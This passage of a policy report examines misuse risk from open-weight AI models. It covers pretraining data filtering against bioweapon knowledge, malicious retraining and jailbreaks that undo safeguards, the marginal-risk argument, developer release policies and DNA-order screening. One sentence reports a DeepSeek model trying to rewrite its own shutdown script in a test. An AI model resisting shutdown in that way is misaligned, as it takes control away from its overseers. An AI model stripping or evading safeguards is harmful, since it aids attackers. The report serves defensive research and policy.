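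The verdict is now out of date. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched leading US models in two outside evaluations of cyber skills. It is much harder to argue that such a model lacks the ability to cause catastrophic harm.

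### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns how to make a weapon, a user who removes its refusals gains much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. The models shared a design and had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one on an ordinary collection of text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

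The filter first flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. This took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version used only the keywords and removed 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless.

The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered model on the target subject. They did no better than chance on one version of WMDP, the public test used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

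O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,500 novels. Earlier defences, which were added after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. Retraining on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of those earlier defences, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

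This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good data harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. The cost and expertise required would deter most novices, but probably not the well-funded attacker whom Wallace and colleagues assumed.

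Filtering fails when the information comes from outside the model. Filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A second defence, added after training, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and outside information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find a dangerous document by searching, a person can too, so the model may add little. This argument is less convincing for a novice who can find a scientific paper but can't understand it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested how well a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search for information about it.

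OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one without that reduction. This result from the gpt-oss study doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material is very different from removing it. A model may need to read something only a few times to learn it. Filtering may also work poorly for cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

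Researchers have since looked for methods stronger than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a subject out of the training data and also actively suppressed it during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as one protected only by filtering. Their model had just 1 billion parameters, and the subject was ordinary medicine.

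*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models, even though larger models might be expected to be better at piecing the missing knowledge together from fragments. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times that size.

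### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen without it. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds very little danger, and withholding it denies people the benefits of open weights. Researchers can study open weights in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the restricted questions on BioTIER, so by that measure another open model of the same quality would add almost no risk.

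The argument depends on which models count as already available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking. This was reasonable in 2025, because the public could find universal jailbreaks for most models, but it is much less reasonable for the best-protected models of late 2026. Anyone can open an account and use Fable 5, but FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for it. If a developer published the weights of a model with Fable 5's abilities, comparing the two models' test scores would show no advance, yet attackers would gain everything that Fable 5's classifiers now block. A model with public weights should instead be compared with what attackers can get from a closed model with its safeguards in place.

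A developer can also choose when to release a model. gpt-oss looked less significant after Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out than it would have a few weeks earlier, although its abilities were the same.

Small increases in risk also add up across releases. If each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but after eight releases the chance of success has more than doubled. Two developers could justify each other's releases indefinitely, since each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this.

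A fixed baseline solves the problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already uses one, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A developer could apply both tests, releasing a model only if it adds little to what attackers can get today and the total added since a fixed year is still acceptable. The second test would eventually stop even a developer that is only keeping up with its rivals. That developer could fairly object that holding back achieves nothing while its rivals' models remain online. The objection is sound if its model is no more capable than those already published, but not if it is more capable.

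### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documents that ten leading developers had published with their most popular open models of 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what a maliciously retrained copy could do. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Outsiders could not tell whether developers had done some of this work without describing it.

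The strongest open models now come mostly from Chinese companies, and in the second half of 2026 two of these companies began to publish more about misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August, Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

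The two-week delay gave defenders a head start, which helps if they can repair flaws that fast. But that is a short time to find flaws in thousands of programs, fix them and distribute the fixes, and afterwards everyone had the same model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber tools. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, which show roughly what attackers can do with the model as released, but not what they could do after retraining it.

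The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, published in November, sets stricter requirements. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing of retrained copies necessary before an open release. They sort models into green (full release), yellow (restricted or staged release) and red (no release) zones. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because it has fewer safeguards to stop an attacker from using that ability. They don't give a number for how much lower.

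On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will now approve hosted use and the release of weights separately, so a model that passes for one may fail for the other. This is an improvement, because evidence about a hosted model can be badly misleading about a downloaded one. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. That test concerned misalignment, but a downloaded model also runs without the provider's filters against misuse.

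DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. If it treats everything a closed model can do as already available, it will underestimate how much its own release adds. The policy is also only days old, so it shows what DeepSeek intends but not yet how it will judge a dangerous model.

### Defences outside the model

Once a model's weights are public, the defences that can still improve are mostly outside the model. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA, and many DNA manufacturers check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. These checks work equally well whether the buyer got advice from a downloaded model, a jailbroken one or a textbook.

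A report published by RAND in August 2026 recommends nine such defences against biological attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) groups them by aim: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. One proposal would let only legitimate scientists use the most dangerous biological datasets. This would complement data filtering, whose main weakness is that a model can still be given the missing information from outside.

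The defence needed depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that a lone attacker may fail for lack of materials, but a state can usually get them and has to be deterred. The hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

These defences can change every term in Clymer and colleagues' risk formula. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, screening reduces the chance that each one succeeds, and faster vaccines reduce the damage. In the invented example with ten attempts a year, publishing the weights would bring the added deaths back towards 56.5 a year, far above the developer's limit of 10. If new screening stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the assistant would still add about 28 deaths a year. The screening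 would have to stop more than 82% of them for the developer to publish the weights and stay within its limit.

That calculation assumes that the model doesn't help anyone get past the screening. This is doubtful, which is why BioTIER's strictest tier includes questions about evading checks on DNA orders. ScholarPeer also describes research in which existing screening tools did not reliably catch variants designed with open-source software. The researchers then patched the gap. Outside defences have an advantage here, because a repair at the DNA supplier protects against every copy of every model.

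Tse and colleagues build this idea into their thresholds. They weigh the danger from a model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its release against how much harm society can prevent or absorb. A model could therefore be acceptable in a well-protected society but not in a poorly protected one. But anyone can download open weights, and contagious diseases cross borders, so for pandemic weapons a developer should base its estimate of society's protection on places where screening is weak. It also needs to consider how long the protection will last, because it can't take the weights back if a government relaxes its screening rules five years later.
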